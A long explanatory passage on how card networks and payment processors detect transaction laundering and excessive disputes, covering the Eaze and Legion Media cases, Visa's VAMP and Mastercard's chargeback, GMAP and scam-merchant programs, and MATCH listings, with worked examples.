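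As LexBlog explains, the rule covers telephone sales. Authorities have to use other laws against most online laundering, and in the two cases described below they used bank fraud and consumer-protection statutes. The card networks' ban has no such limit, so a processor can close an account for laundering even if the sales didn't involve a phone call.

If Ana's company sells the pills itself, the sale is between the cardholder and the merchant, so on a plain reading it isn't factoring, even if she sells by phone. It would still breach her agreement with the processor if that agreement covered only workshops.

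### Comparing the website with the payments

Mastercard requires every acquirer to review its merchants periodically for transaction laundering. Section 6.2.2.8 of its Security Rules also recommends specific checks on online merchants, but only for acquirers in its Europe region, excluding 12 countries there, including Turkey and Ukraine. An American acquirer therefore has to look for laundering but can largely choose how.

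| Sign on Mastercard's list | Why it may point to laundering | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Products unrelated to the merchant's business or category code | The account may be serving a different seller | The merchant has added a product line |
| Unrealistic promotions, including countdown timers | The site may exist to collect payments quickly before it closes | Pushy marketing |
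| Customer service that nobody answers, or contact details without the merchant's name | One support desk may serve many fronts | A very small business with a free email address |
| A very low approval rate | Issuers may be refusing stolen card numbers | A technical fault |
| Many payments with a missing or wrong card security code | Somebody may be working through a list of card numbers | Subscription renewals, which often omit the code |
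| Cards saved for later use without 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer check the cardholder's identity | The cardholder may not have agreed to future charges | The merchant wants a quicker checkout |
| Heavy volume from countries that the merchant doesn't target | The customers may belong to another business | A product has become popular abroad |

The first three checks examine the website. A crawler, which is software that reads web pages automatically, can save a copy of the site when the processor approves the merchant and compare later versions with it. Some crawlers also detect cloned sites. Mastercard's guide for acquirers suggests limiting a sponsored merchant to three web addresses. The guide also warns about customers who open several accounts with similar email addresses or shared phone numbers. A processor can search for the same pattern among its merchants.

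Reviewing a merchant's website helps only if the processor acts on what it finds. In May 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that a court had held the payment processor CLIQ in contempt of an earlier order. CLIQ had accepted applications listing "obviously false" websites without investigating further, and had ignored evidence of shell companies. The court imposed $6.5 million in sanctions for these and other violations.

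Even when a website looks genuine, its payments may not match what it sells. If Ana's site sells only $100 tickets and $40 downloads, a long run of $73 payments can't have come from it. Mastercard recommends watching for sales at abnormal hours, sudden activity on a dormant account, and internet addresses that don't match the merchant.

A test purchase can provide more direct evidence. A reviewer who orders dog food from a suspected front finds out whether the shop can deliver it. If the reviewer has identified a suspected hidden seller, ordering from that seller is usually more revealing, because the card statement shows whose account took the payment.

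When these signs appear, Mastercard suggests that the acquirer pause payouts to the merchant or block them temporarily. That can be unfair if the alerts are unreliable. To use invented figures, suppose an acquirer has 10,000 online merchants, of which 50 are laundering payments, and its software flags 80% of the launderers and 2% of the honest merchants. It would flag 40 launderers and 199 honest merchants, so about five out of six alerts would be wrong. A reviewer should normally look for a second sign before holding anyone's money. If the acquirer closes the account for laundering, it must list the merchant on MATCH under reason code 03.

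All these checks test whether the merchant sells what it said it would sell. A business run by software would pass them if it sold exactly what it had declared, regardless of who, if anyone, was behind it.

### Marijuana sold as dog products

Eaze ran an online marketplace for marijuana delivery. Many US banks refuse card payments for marijuana, which is illegal under federal law even where a state allows it. Prosecutors said Eaze's customers nevertheless made $150 million in card payments between 2016 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eaze Consultants Convicted for Hiding Pot Transactions From Banks*.

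Two consultants, Hamid Akhavan and Ruben Weigand, arranged this with others, including people who ran Eaze. *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes more than a dozen phony merchants that appeared to be online shops selling goods such as dog products, diving gear, green tea or face cream. Shell companies opened the merchant accounts with acquirers outside the United States. Akhavan led the scheme, and Weigand dealt with the acquirers.

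When a customer bought marijuana, the charge went through one of these accounts. The issuer saw the name of a shop such as happypuppybox.com and a false category code, and approved the payment.

The group also arranged fake visits to the shops' websites, so traffic figures alone would not have exposed them. An Eaze customer who looked up the web address on their card statement reached a page connected with Eaze, while a bank investigator who typed the same address saw only the front. A reviewer therefore can't assume that customers see the same site the reviewer does.

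Other evidence was harder to hide. The false codes included those for stenographic services, freight and piano shops, none of which matched the goods that prosecutors say the sites displayed. Many of the sites claimed to be British but listed American customer service numbers. The group worried that confused customers would phone their banks and mention marijuana. A test purchase from Eaze would probably have appeared on the card statement under the name of one of the fronts.

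Dispute monitoring would probably have been much less useful, because the customers received the marijuana they had ordered. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, later said that "no one lost money" and that the banks had profited.

A former chief executive of Eaze pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution at trial, Retail Banker International reports, and Eaze cooperated and avoided charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office credits the FBI with the investigation and does not say that monitoring by a bank or card network uncovered the scheme.

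The defence argued that the banks knew what their cardholders were buying and chose to ignore it. The jury convicted both men in March 2021. That June, Rakoff sentenced Akhavan to 30 months in prison and Weigand to 15.

They appealed, arguing among other things that banks would have approved the payments even with accurate information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Weigand (Akhavan)* (2022). Bank officers' testimony and the banks' own rules gave the jury enough evidence that accurate names, locations and category codes would have mattered. The prosecution also didn't have to prove that the men meant to harm the banks, only that they intended to obtain bank property by false statements.

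The courts took longer to settle how much Akhavan should forfeit. He had charged about $17.2 million for his services, or 11% of the $156.2 million that the government counted as the scheme's gross proceeds. Rakoff first ordered him to forfeit the full $17.2 million, then cut this to $103,750, the value of the Eaze shares Akhavan had received. Rakoff reasoned that the larger sum was out of proportion to an offence with a maximum fine of $1 million.

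The appeals court told Rakoff to reconsider, because a forfeiture equal to the proceeds of a fraud isn't excessive merely because it exceeds the maximum fine. The court also considered banks harmed because they had processed payments they would otherwise have refused. In 2023 Akhavan and Weigand asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The convictions still stood in January 2024, when Rakoff ordered Akhavan to forfeit $17 million (Lee, *After Loss in Eaze Bank Fraud Trial Akhavan Hit With $17M Forfeiture*).

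### Legion Media and its straw signers

Legion Media's operators allegedly used far more fronts. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2024) accuses Harshil Topiwala and Kirtan Patel of taking part in billing scams that cost consumers more than $200 million. Besides selling diet and skin products, the two allegedly managed hundreds of merchant accounts for a separate scam, in which people received a message that appeared to come from a company such as Verizon, paid a small shipping fee for a prize, and then found repeated charges on their cards.

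The accounts belonged to shell companies, each with a recruited "straw signer" on the application. Topiwala and Patel's companies paid a Nevada firm, Reseller Consultants, more than $600,000 to find the signers, and its pay depended on how much money passed through the accounts. The Justice Department sued the firm in December 2023, in a case named after another company, CB Surety. Carson Now reports that CB Surety's owner, Thomas Eide, later pleaded guilty to bank fraud conspiracy. He and others had recruited straw owners, built fake websites and handed the accounts to clients who couldn't have opened their own.

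Eide's group also made small sham payments through the accounts, which can make a chargeback rate look lower if the processor counts only the number of sales. Measuring disputes by value as well makes the rate harder to disguise, because a thousand $1 payments add only $1,000 to sales.

The FTC lists 33 of the shell companies with accounts at one processor, Humboldt Merchant Services, along with their signers' initials. In every case, the company's name starts with the same letter as the signer's first name. For example, the signer for Drakona Beaming Gardens had the initials D.C., and the signer for Harith Cool Group had the initials H.S. Humboldt approved five of the 33 in September 2021. The pattern stands out in a list, but a reviewer who opened one application at a time could easily have missed it.

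The accounts had other links:

- Topiwala signed contracts with the shells on behalf of a warehouse that was supposed to ship their goods, and the applications included these contracts as evidence.
- The names on card statements followed a few formulas, usually the company's name or initials plus "Shop", "Brands" or "Products".
- Money often left several shells' bank accounts on the same day for a single account belonging to Pinnacle Payments, one of Topiwala's companies.
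- Some customers had charges from more than one shell.
- When one sales organisation held back the shells' money, Topiwala threatened to close more than 100 accounts there.

The last of these should have been conclusive, since one man was speaking for more than 100 supposedly separate merchants. The shells' banks would have had the best view of the transfers to Pinnacle, but a processor could have found the customers who recurred across the shells. Mastercard requires acquirers to notice when the same card number appears within 60 days at two merchants that charge customers until they cancel, and to verify that the sales are genuine.

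Processors closed some of the accounts because of high chargebacks or suspected laundering. The State AG Report says Legion Media and its warehouse partner, Sloan Health Products, later settled with the FTC.

In September 2026 Humboldt agreed to pay $12 million to settle its own case, without admitting wrongdoing. According to Payments Dive, the FTC says Humboldt processed about $100 million through more than 1,000 sham accounts between 2021 and 2023. That averages less than $100,000 per account, so each could have looked like a small shop. But *FTC Takes Action Against Payment Processor Humboldt Merchant Services* (San Bernardino American News, 2026) reports that the accounts' chargeback rates were typically almost ten times what the card networks consider excessive. The FTC also alleges that Humboldt moved sham accounts to a lower-risk bank identification number so that issuers would approve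 more of their payments, which would have weakened one of the signs on Mastercard's list, a low approval rate.

Humboldt says the events took place under former managers and that many of the controls in the settlement already exist. The proposed order would ban it from serving certain online sellers whose only address is a rented mailbox, including new ones. Honest small businesses also rent mailboxes, so such an address is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a company is a shell.

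Better software won't prevent transaction laundering if a processor's staff are helping the launderer. The FTC (2022) accused Electronic Payment Systems of opening accounts for fictitious companies in 2012 and 2013 on behalf of Money Now Funding, a business-opportunity scam. Its employees allegedly also advised the scammers on spreading charges among accounts to avoid detection.

### How much laundering goes undetected

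No independent test seems to have measured what share of front websites these checks catch. The Department of Homeland Security could test document checks by submitting known fakes, and an acquirer could similarly arrange for controlled front merchants to apply and count how many its reviewers found.

There is no reliable estimate of how common transaction laundering is. Mastercard, which also sells anti-fraud tools, cites figures for scam websites. In April 2024 the security company Recorded Future identified a network of more than 600 fraudulent shops, and a *Guardian* investigation that year found more than 800,000 victims of fake designer shops. These figures come from networks that investigators happened to uncover, and they count scams rather than laundering. A scam shop may have an account in its own name, and a launderer may deliver exactly what the customer ordered.

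Court cases give firmer sums, but only for schemes that were discovered. Unlike Legion Media's victims, who faced unauthorised charges, Eaze's customers had little reason to complain, so any count based on complaints or chargebacks probably underrepresents cases like Eaze's.

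## Monitoring disputes, fraud and suspected scams

Visa and Mastercard count each merchant's chargebacks (which Visa calls disputes) and fraud reports, and can charge the acquirer if there are too many. Issuers must send the network a fraud report when a cardholder reports a fraudulent payment, even if they never charge it back. These records are most useful against sellers that charge stolen cards, bill people without permission or deliver nothing.

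Each network has its own formula, so a merchant can be within Visa's limits and over Mastercard's, or the reverse.

### Visa's ratio

In 2025 Visa merged its separate dispute and fraud programs into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), which uses one formula:

*VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled card-not-present payments*

Card-not-present payments are mainly online and phone sales. The formula ignores the value of each payment, so a $5 dispute counts as much as a $5,000 one. Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* explains that Visa counts each dispute or fraud report in the calendar month it receives it, and divides by the number of payments from that same month. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* says Visa divides by the previous month's payments, but payabl.'s *Mastercard GMAP* (2026), a guide from an acquirer, agrees with Stripe.

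Visa excludes two kinds of event, provided it has the information when it extracts the month's data:

- **Disputes resolved early.** The merchant can refund the customer through a service such as Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution before the dispute becomes formal. Any fraud report on the same payment still counts, according to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, another acquirer's guide.
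- **Fraud reports that qualify for Compelling Evidence 3.0.** Under this Visa rule, a merchant can answer a fraud claim by showing that the same customer made earlier purchases without disputing them.

Visa publishes the limits below, and PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) gives the fees. An event is one fraud report or one dispute.

| Who is over the limit | Ratio | Minimum events a month | Fee per event |
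|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 50 to under 70 basis points (0.5% to 0.7%) | 1,500 | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 70 basis points or more | 1,500 | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 150 basis points (1.5%) or more; 220 in most regions until 1 April 2026 | 1,500 | $8 |

In Visa's CEMEA region, the merchant limit is still 220 basis points, but the minimum is only 150 events worth at least $75,000. PayPal's list of network changes for autumn 2026 includes no new VAMP limits or fees. Checkout.com says Visa charges nothing the first time a merchant or acquirer goes over a limit in any 12-month period.

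Visa applies the merchant limit only when the acquirer is within its own limits. According to PayPal, if the acquirer exceeds them, the fees apply to merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more. An acquirer whose merchants all had a ratio of 1.4% would be at twice the "excessive" level for acquirers, so acquirers have good reason to set stricter merchant limits than Visa's.

Visa also looks for card testing, in which fraudsters try many card details to find ones that work. A merchant reaches Visa's limit if Visa detects at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of the merchant's authorization requests. Checkout.com lists an $8 fee per event for merchants that reach the limit, whereas Stripe says Visa doesn't fine them.

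### Two shops under VAMP

Suppose an electronics shop has 2,000 events on 120,000 payments in a month. Its ratio is 167 basis points, which is over the 150-point limit, and its event count is over the 1,500 minimum. After the free first month, it would owe $16,000 a month. Before April 2026 it would have owed nothing, because the limit was 220 basis points. To get below the current limit, it would have to eliminate 201 events.

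Ordinary exporters do incur these fees. Antom's *How Merchants Can Prepare for Visa's New VAMP Standards in 2026* describes a Chinese electronics company with more than $1 million in monthly sales that was fined $12,800. At $8 per event, that fine corresponds to 1,600 events, just over the minimum.

A gift shop has 300 events on 5,000 payments. Its ratio is 600 basis points, more than three times the electronics shop's, but Visa doesn't class the gift shop as excessive because it has fewer than 1,500 events.

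The gift shop's events still count towards its acquirer's ratio. If the acquirer's other merchants have 4,800 events on a million payments, their ratio is 48 basis points, just within the limit. Adding the gift shop raises it to 51, which puts the acquirer above standard. The gift shop then owes $4 an event, or $1,200 a month. The acquirer could get back under its limit by closing the gift shop's account, even though Visa has never identified the shop as a problem.

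Visa says this pressure works. *What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security* (Fabara, 2026), by Visa's chief risk officer, reports that the ratio among acquirers over the limit fell 45% in one quarter. The figures are hard to interpret. Acquirers that Visa picks out after a bad month would often improve anyway, and only "nearly half" of them did. Fabara also credits acquirers' moves away from high-risk business and wider use of early-refund tools, which lower the ratio by removing disputes from the count. Some of the improvement may come from merchants losing their accounts, while their customers' complaints moved elsewhere.

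### Mastercard's chargeback and fraud programs

Mastercard's Excessive Chargeback Program leaves out fraud reports and uses the previous month's sales:

*Chargeback rate = chargebacks this month ÷ payments last month*

The choice of month matters when sales change quickly. If a shop has 8,000 payments in December, 4,000 in January and 100 chargebacks in January, its Mastercard rate is 1.25%, because Mastercard divides by December's payments. Visa divides by January's, which would give 2.5%. *Mastercard GMAP*, a guide from the chargeback company Justt, says Mastercard's method is therefore easier on seasonal businesses. The method raises the rate of a fast-growing merchant, because it divides the chargebacks from a larger month's sales by a smaller month's payments.

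The program has two levels. An Excessive Chargeback Merchant has at least 100 chargebacks and a rate of 1.5% or more. A High Excessive Chargeback Merchant has at least 300 and a rate of 3% or more.

A merchant falls under the separate Excessive Fraud Merchant program only if it meets all of these conditions in a month:

- It has at least 1,000 online Mastercard payments.
- Its fraud chargebacks total more than $50,000.
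- Its fraud chargeback rate is more than 0.5%.
- It uses 3-D Secure identity checks for no more than 10% of its payments. The figure is 50% in countries that legally require strong authentication.

Stripe lists these monthly fines:

| Months over the limit | Excessive chargebacks | High excessive chargebacks | Excessive fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
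| 3 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 to 6 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 7 to 11 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 12 to 18 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 19 or more | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

From the fourth month, the chargeback programs add $5 for each chargeback above 300. A merchant at the lower level for a full year would owe at least $192,000, including $175,000 for the last six months. A merchant leaves the program after three consecutive months below the limit. A merchant over both the fraud and chargeback limits pays only the fraud program's fine.

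### The Global Merchant Audit Program

On 1 April 2027 Mastercard will bring these programs into a new Global Merchant Audit Program and add two levels that apply even to very small merchants. Mastercard's bulletin is not public, according to IXOPAY's *Mastercard GMAP* (2026). Checkout.com's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026) confirms the date and main changes but gives no thresholds. The merchant thresholds here come from payabl., and several payment vendors give the same ones.

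The new levels use a third formula:

*Ratio = (fraud reports + non-fraud chargebacks) ÷ last month's sales*

| Level | Minimum value of fraud and non-fraud chargebacks | Ratio | Monthly fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Dispute Merchant | $5,000 | 5% | Nothing for six months, then $5,000, rising to $25,000 |
| Excessive Dispute Merchant | $10,000 | 50% | $5,000 at first, $100,000 from month three, $300,000 from month 19 |

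Either level can apply to a merchant with only five payments in the month. The fines are from ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*, which also gives acquirer limits of 0.5% and 0.7%, the same as Visa's. After 19 months over the higher limit, an acquirer could lose its Mastercard licence.

After two months, Mastercard may notify issuers about a High Dispute Merchant. Issuers could then decline more of the merchant's payments, even before its first fine.

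An Excessive Dispute Merchant faces much worse consequences. After two months at this level, it becomes liable for fraud chargebacks on payments from the three months before Mastercard identified it, and for fraudulent payments in the following six months. At $20,000 of fraudulent payments a month, that could come to $180,000, including $60,000 from sales it may have thought were final. According to Justt, the merchant also loses the protection of 3-D Secure, which normally moves fraud losses to the issuer. A reserve based on ordinary chargebacks could be far too small to cover these losses.

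It is unclear whether merchants will be able to contest these chargebacks. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* says they will not, but the company's other guide says current rules allow it and that Mastercard has not yet revised its Chargeback Guide.

From April, Mastercard will also monitor sponsored merchants individually in its existing chargeback and fraud programs, using each merchant's own number whenever the payment message includes one. It currently uses the merchant number assigned by the acquirer, which many sponsored merchants may share, so a bad seller's chargebacks can be hidden in the facilitator's total.

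Paddle hid PC Vark's chargeback rate among those of its other sellers in much the same way. ChargebackHelp expects the change to affect merchants of record too, but a company like Paddle presents itself as the only merchant. If its payment messages don't include a number for each supplier, Mastercard will still see only one total.

The limit for an Excessive Chargeback Merchant will also fall, from 1.5% to 1.3% in 2029, 1.1% in 2030 and 0.9% in 2031. The minimum will remain 100 chargebacks.

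Mastercard is widening its Questionable Merchant Audit Program, which covers merchants that issuers suspect of deception or of colluding in fraud, on the same date. The minimum volume for a case will fall from $50,000 to $10,000, and Mastercard will normally examine 30 days of payments instead of 120. It will also stop exempting merchants more than six months old from one of the program's tests. Under ChargebackHelp's reading of the revised test, a merchant would qualify if 70% of its sales were fraudulent and issuers declined 20% of its payments.

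### Why one program misses what another finds

Ana's workshop company is much smaller than either shop. Suppose it sells 200 tickets a month at $100 each. Say it then cancels a workshop, and 60 customers dispute their payments without alleging fraud.

Suppose the electronics shop's 2,000 events are 500 fraud reports, 500 disputes over the same payments and 1,000 other disputes, for a total of 1,500 disputed payments. Suppose also that the gift shop's 300 events are 120 fraud reports, 120 disputes over the same payments and 60 other disputes, for a total of 180 disputed payments averaging $40 each. The table applies each network's formula as if all the cards belonged to that network and sales were the same every month.

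| Test | Electronics shop, 120,000 payments | Gift shop, 5,000 payments | Ana, 200 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's merchant limit | 1.67%: excessive | 6%: too few events | 30%: too few events |
| Mastercard's chargeback limit | 1.25%: within the limit | 3.6% and 180 chargebacks: over the limit | 30%, but only 60 chargebacks |
| High Dispute Merchant, from April 2027 | 1.25%: within the limit | 3.6%: within the limit | 30% and $6,000: over the limit |

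Each merchant is over exactly one of the three limits. The minimums cause much of the difference. Some minimum is necessary, because a shop with 50 sales and one dispute has a rate of 2%, which could easily be bad luck. But a minimum of 1,500 events exempts most small businesses, including dishonest ones. Mastercard's new test combines a small dollar minimum with a much higher ratio, so it applies to small accounts only when a large share of their sales goes wrong.

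This should make it harder to hide bad sales by spreading them over many accounts, as CardReady did. If 20 sham companies each had 50 chargebacks of $100 a month, none would reach the current minimum of 100 chargebacks. But each would reach the new $5,000 minimum, and would be over the limit if it had made 1,000 or fewer sales the month before.

Ana would pay no fine for one bad month, and Mastercard would close her case after three good months. Her acquirer might still raise her reserve.

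New accounts are a problem for all these programs because disputes take time to arrive. Mastercard also divides by the previous month's sales, which a merchant in its first month doesn't have. Both networks have introduced rules that rely on earlier signs of trouble.

### The scam-merchant rule

Since 24 July 2026 Mastercard has required acquirers to investigate a merchant within 72 hours if it shows certain signs of running a scam. Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* lists the triggers. Three apply only to new merchants, meaning those with less than six months of Mastercard payments and more than 500 payments a month:

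- Refunds and chargebacks together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days.
- Two issuers each report at least one payment that the cardholder authorised because the merchant tricked them.
- Two or more issuers send chargebacks whose documents mention a scam, manipulation or something similar.

Three more apply to every merchant:

- The share of payments that issuers approve falls by at least half, or below 30%, over 72 hours in which the merchant processes more than 25 purchases. Mastercard ignores drops caused by system outages and some card-testing attacks.
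- Mastercard writes to the acquirer linking the merchant to a suspected scam.
- A company that monitors merchants for the acquirer reports a possible scam or illegal activity.

If the gift shop were three months old, its 180 chargebacks and another 80 refunds would bring its combined rate to 5.2%, enough to require an investigation. Ana's 200 sales a month are too few for the new-merchant triggers. She averages about 20 sales in 72 hours, so she would normally be exempt from the approval test too. Her acquirer would have to investigate only if Mastercard or a monitoring company alerted it.

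The acquirer typically checks the merchant's website for misleading claims, examines recent payments and asks the merchant for an explanation or documents. If it believes the merchant is running a scam, it must immediately stop all the merchant's Mastercard and Maestro payments and must list the merchant on MATCH. If it clears the merchant, it records its reasons and keeps monitoring the account.

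The sources differ on what acquirers must do within 72 hours. Hyman (2026), in the Mastercard article *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts*, says they must "initiate" an investigation. Checkout.com says they must also reach a preliminary decision. That leaves an honest merchant very little time to find invoices or delivery records, especially over a weekend.

Mastercard set the deadline because scam shops open quickly and the usual warnings come too late. The fraudster in the earlier example, who charged $5,000 a day, would charge $15,000 in three days. A processor could instead pause payouts on the first day and give the merchant longer to answer. This would protect much of the money without closing an honest business, but new charges could continue in the meantime, so more cardholders might be harmed.

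The investigation Checkout.com describes does not require the investigator to speak to a person. A business run by software could answer the questions and supply documents. It might never trigger an investigation if it delivered what it sold and had few refunds.

Visa introduced a comparable program, the Merchant Elevated Risk Program, in Asia Pacific on 9 October 2026. It considers fraud, disputes and declined payments together, and Stripe says Visa doesn't publish the thresholds. According to Checkout.com's *What is the Visa Merchant Elevated Risk Program?*, the acquirer must refute Visa's finding within ten days or close the account. Stripe says only that it might have to close the account in some circumstances. Visa may also let issuers dispute payments after the normal deadline. Keeping the thresholds secret makes them harder for fraudsters to exploit, but honest merchants can't tell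 how close they are to losing their accounts.

### False positives

Ordinary returns can trigger the scam rule. If a new clothes shop makes 1,000 sales a month and refunds 60 customers who ordered the wrong size, its rate is 6% even if nobody complains. Checkout.com explains that Mastercard counts refunds because a scam merchant may refund quickly to avoid chargebacks, or its misleading advertising may lead customers to keep asking for their money back. Paddle's quick refunds to PC Vark's customers show that the concern is real. But refunds alone are weak evidence in a business where returns are normal, so the investigator should check why customers sent the goods back.

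Checkout.com acknowledges that false positives are possible, but neither it nor Hyman says how many of the investigated merchants are honest. Hyman also describes a separate Mastercard tool that warns issuers about risky merchants. In a trial with one issuer, it detected about 80% of the merchants that the issuer had identified as risky, some of them 90 days earlier. An acquirer or issuer can't tell how far to trust the tool without knowing how many honest merchants it also flagged.

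### Friendly fraud and refunds

In friendly fraud, a customer disputes a legitimate payment, often because they don't recognise the name on their card statement. The dispute still counts in both networks' programs even if the merchant wins it. If the electronics shop won half of its 1,500 disputes, it would recover some money, but its Visa ratio would still be 167 basis points.

Stripe gives two reasons why card networks count disputes regardless of who wins them. Waiting for every outcome could delay the figures by months, and the networks care more about how well a merchant prevents disputes than about how many it wins. The first reason is reasonable for a monthly warning system but is a weaker justification for fines, since Visa could refund a fee once the merchant had won.

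A refund doesn't reliably keep a payment out of the count either, because an issuer can still report fraud on a payment the merchant has refunded. Shopify's *Fraud and dispute monitoring programs* says the only exception is a refund that goes through as a reversal within two hours of the sale. *Mastercard GMAP* (Mahdenko, 2026), a guide from the payment company Solidgate, is therefore too optimistic in saying that a fast refund removes both the chargeback and the fraud report. Cancelling a suspicious payment before taking the money is safer, because issuers don't have to report fraud on payments that were only authorised.

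A new merchant that refunds unhappy customers can reduce its Visa disputes but move closer to Mastercard's 5% trigger. Refunding is usually still better, because a chargeback counts towards the same 5% and also costs a dispute fee.

### Double counting

If a cardholder reports a payment as fraud and the issuer also disputes it, Visa counts the payment twice. The electronics shop's 2,000 events came from 1,500 payments. If Visa counted each payment once, the shop's ratio would be 125 basis points, below the limit, and the shop would save $16,000 a month.

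Fabara (2025), in *New security program refresh takes aim at payments fraud*, says Visa included all disputes to encourage merchants to improve their products, marketing and fraud controls. This explains why Visa counts a complaint about a broken product, but not why one stolen card should count twice.

Checkout.com says Visa raised its limits and lowered its fees to allow for the change. The adjustment helps a merchant more if its disputes are all about late deliveries, because those are counted only once. If its problem payments all bring both a fraud report and a dispute, it reaches the 1.5% limit when only 0.75% of its payments go wrong. Mastercard's new ratio avoids the double counting by adding only non-fraud chargebacks to the fraud reports.

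## Terminating an account and listing it on MATCH

A merchant that stays over the networks' limits or fails a scam investigation will probably lose its account. It can apply to another processor, but if it is listed on MATCH, Mastercard's database of terminated merchants, every other acquirer can see the termination for five years.

### From warning to final payout

How much warning a merchant gets depends on why the processor wants to end the relationship. Stripe gave 14 days' notice to a business it classed as restricted, according to *DRN-5886026*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms in the UK. Stripe can suspend an account without notice if it suspects fraud or the merchant hasn't answered a request for documents, according to Merchant Decoder's *Stripe froze my account*. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a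 clause that lets Stripe close an account "at any time for any reason" once it gives notice.

Card payments then stop, and the processor usually holds the money it hasn't yet paid out, because customers can still dispute earlier sales. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5462885*, Stripe closed a sole trader's account two months after he opened it and held £1,062.59 for 120 days. The ombudsman found this fair and in line with common practice, and Stripe later released the money.

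Suppose Stripe closes Ana's account while holding $12,000. If 15 customers then charge back $100 tickets, and each dispute costs her another $15, she receives $10,275 when the hold ends. If the disputes exceed the balance, Stripe may take the rest from her reserve, her linked bank account or a backup payment method. Its terms also appear to let it use a related company's Stripe balance. If Ana sold workshops three months ahead, a 120-day hold would give the last customers only 30 days after the event to complain before Stripe released the money. Stripe would still be taking some risk, because an acquirer can be liable for 180 days.

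A processor that is entitled to hold a merchant's money isn't always entitled to return it to the buyer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5762794*, a company sold a watch for £2,680, which the buyer paid in four instalments after several failed attempts with other card details. Stripe closed the seller's account and returned the payments without asking the seller anything. The ombudsman agreed that the payments looked suspicious but ordered Stripe to pay the seller £2,680, because Stripe could have held the money and asked questions. By contrast, Bennett, in *DRN-5184685*, found that Worldpay had acted reasonably in holding a merchant's funds, which the payer later charged back.

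A merchant can appeal to the processor but has few ways to force a reversal. Stripe's terms require individual arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, though Merchant Decoder says small claims court remains available. British merchants can complain to the ombudsman, who rarely overrules a processor's choice of customers.

American courts may be more receptive to claims about the money. In 2025 a federal court in Ohio considered a suit by two online merchants who accused a bank and its payment processor of misstating fees and mishandling chargebacks. The court dismissed their negligence claims because Ohio law limits such claims for purely financial losses, according to Orrick's *Ohio district court narrows merchants’ claims against bank and payment processor* (2025). But ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the court let them pursue both companies for conversion, the wrongful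 taking or keeping of someone's property. A merchant may therefore do better to claim conversion than negligence.

### When an acquirer must list a merchant

Under Mastercard's February 2025 rules, an acquirer must list a merchant if the relationship is ending and it has reason to believe that one of the reasons below applies. It has five calendar days from the earliest of these events:

- It decides to close the account.
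- The merchant gives notice that it is leaving.
- It learns of a problem that fits one of the reasons.

A merchant can't avoid a listing by closing its account first. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* says the deadline for listing is one business day, and that an acquirer must list a merchant that meets the criteria even months after closure. An acquirer that fails to list one may have to pay Mastercard a penalty, and may lose a case that the merchant's later acquirer brings under the network's rules.

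| Code | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Account data compromise | Someone got card data through the merchant and used it for fraud |
| 03 | Transaction laundering | The merchant submitted payments that its agreement with the acquirer didn't cover |
| 04 | Excessive chargebacks | More than 1.5% of sales and at least $5,000, over three months |
| 05 | Excessive fraud | At least 8% of sales by value, with ten or more fraudulent payments totalling $5,000, over three months |
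| 06 | Coercion | A cardholder paid because of violence, theft or threats |
| 08 | Questionable Merchant Audit Program | Mastercard's program identified the merchant as questionable |
| 09 | Liquidation or insolvency | The merchant can't pay its debts, or probably won't be able to |
| 10 | Violation of standards | The merchant broke Mastercard's rules on card acceptance |
| 12 | Data security | The merchant didn't meet the card industry's security standards |
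| 13 | Illegal transactions | The merchant made illegal sales |
| 14 | Identity theft | Someone used a stolen identity to open the account |

Stripe's list also includes fraud convictions and collusion, which are not in Mastercard's 2025 edition, and omits coercion.

The wording of code 04 is ambiguous because it compares chargebacks "over the previous three months" with sales "in that month". The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* reads this as three months of chargebacks against three months of sales, which is the sensible reading. Stripe instead describes a single-month test, in which chargebacks exceed 1% of sales and total at least $5,000. Stripe says that winning the disputes later makes no difference.

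The table shows how each version applies to the three merchants from the previous section, assuming the two shops' figures stay the same every month, Ana's 60 chargebacks all fall in one month, and every card belongs to the network in question.

| Test | Electronics shop | Gift shop | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard, three months' sales | 1.25%: below the limit | 3.6%: qualifies | 10%: qualifies |
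| Mastercard, read literally | 3.75%: qualifies | 10.8%: qualifies | 30%: qualifies |
| Stripe's version | 1.25%: qualifies | 3.6%: qualifies | 30%: qualifies |
| Visa's list: 1,000 disputes and 1.8% in a month | 1.25%: below the limit | Too few disputes | Too few disputes |

Ana would owe no monitoring fine for one bad month. But if her processor closed her account because of it, or she decided to leave, the processor would have to list her on MATCH. Small merchants are therefore more exposed to MATCH than to most of the monitoring programs. Visa keeps its own database, the Visa Merchant Screening Service. According to Stripe, the numerical tests for listing a merchant there also require that the merchant failed to fix the problem.

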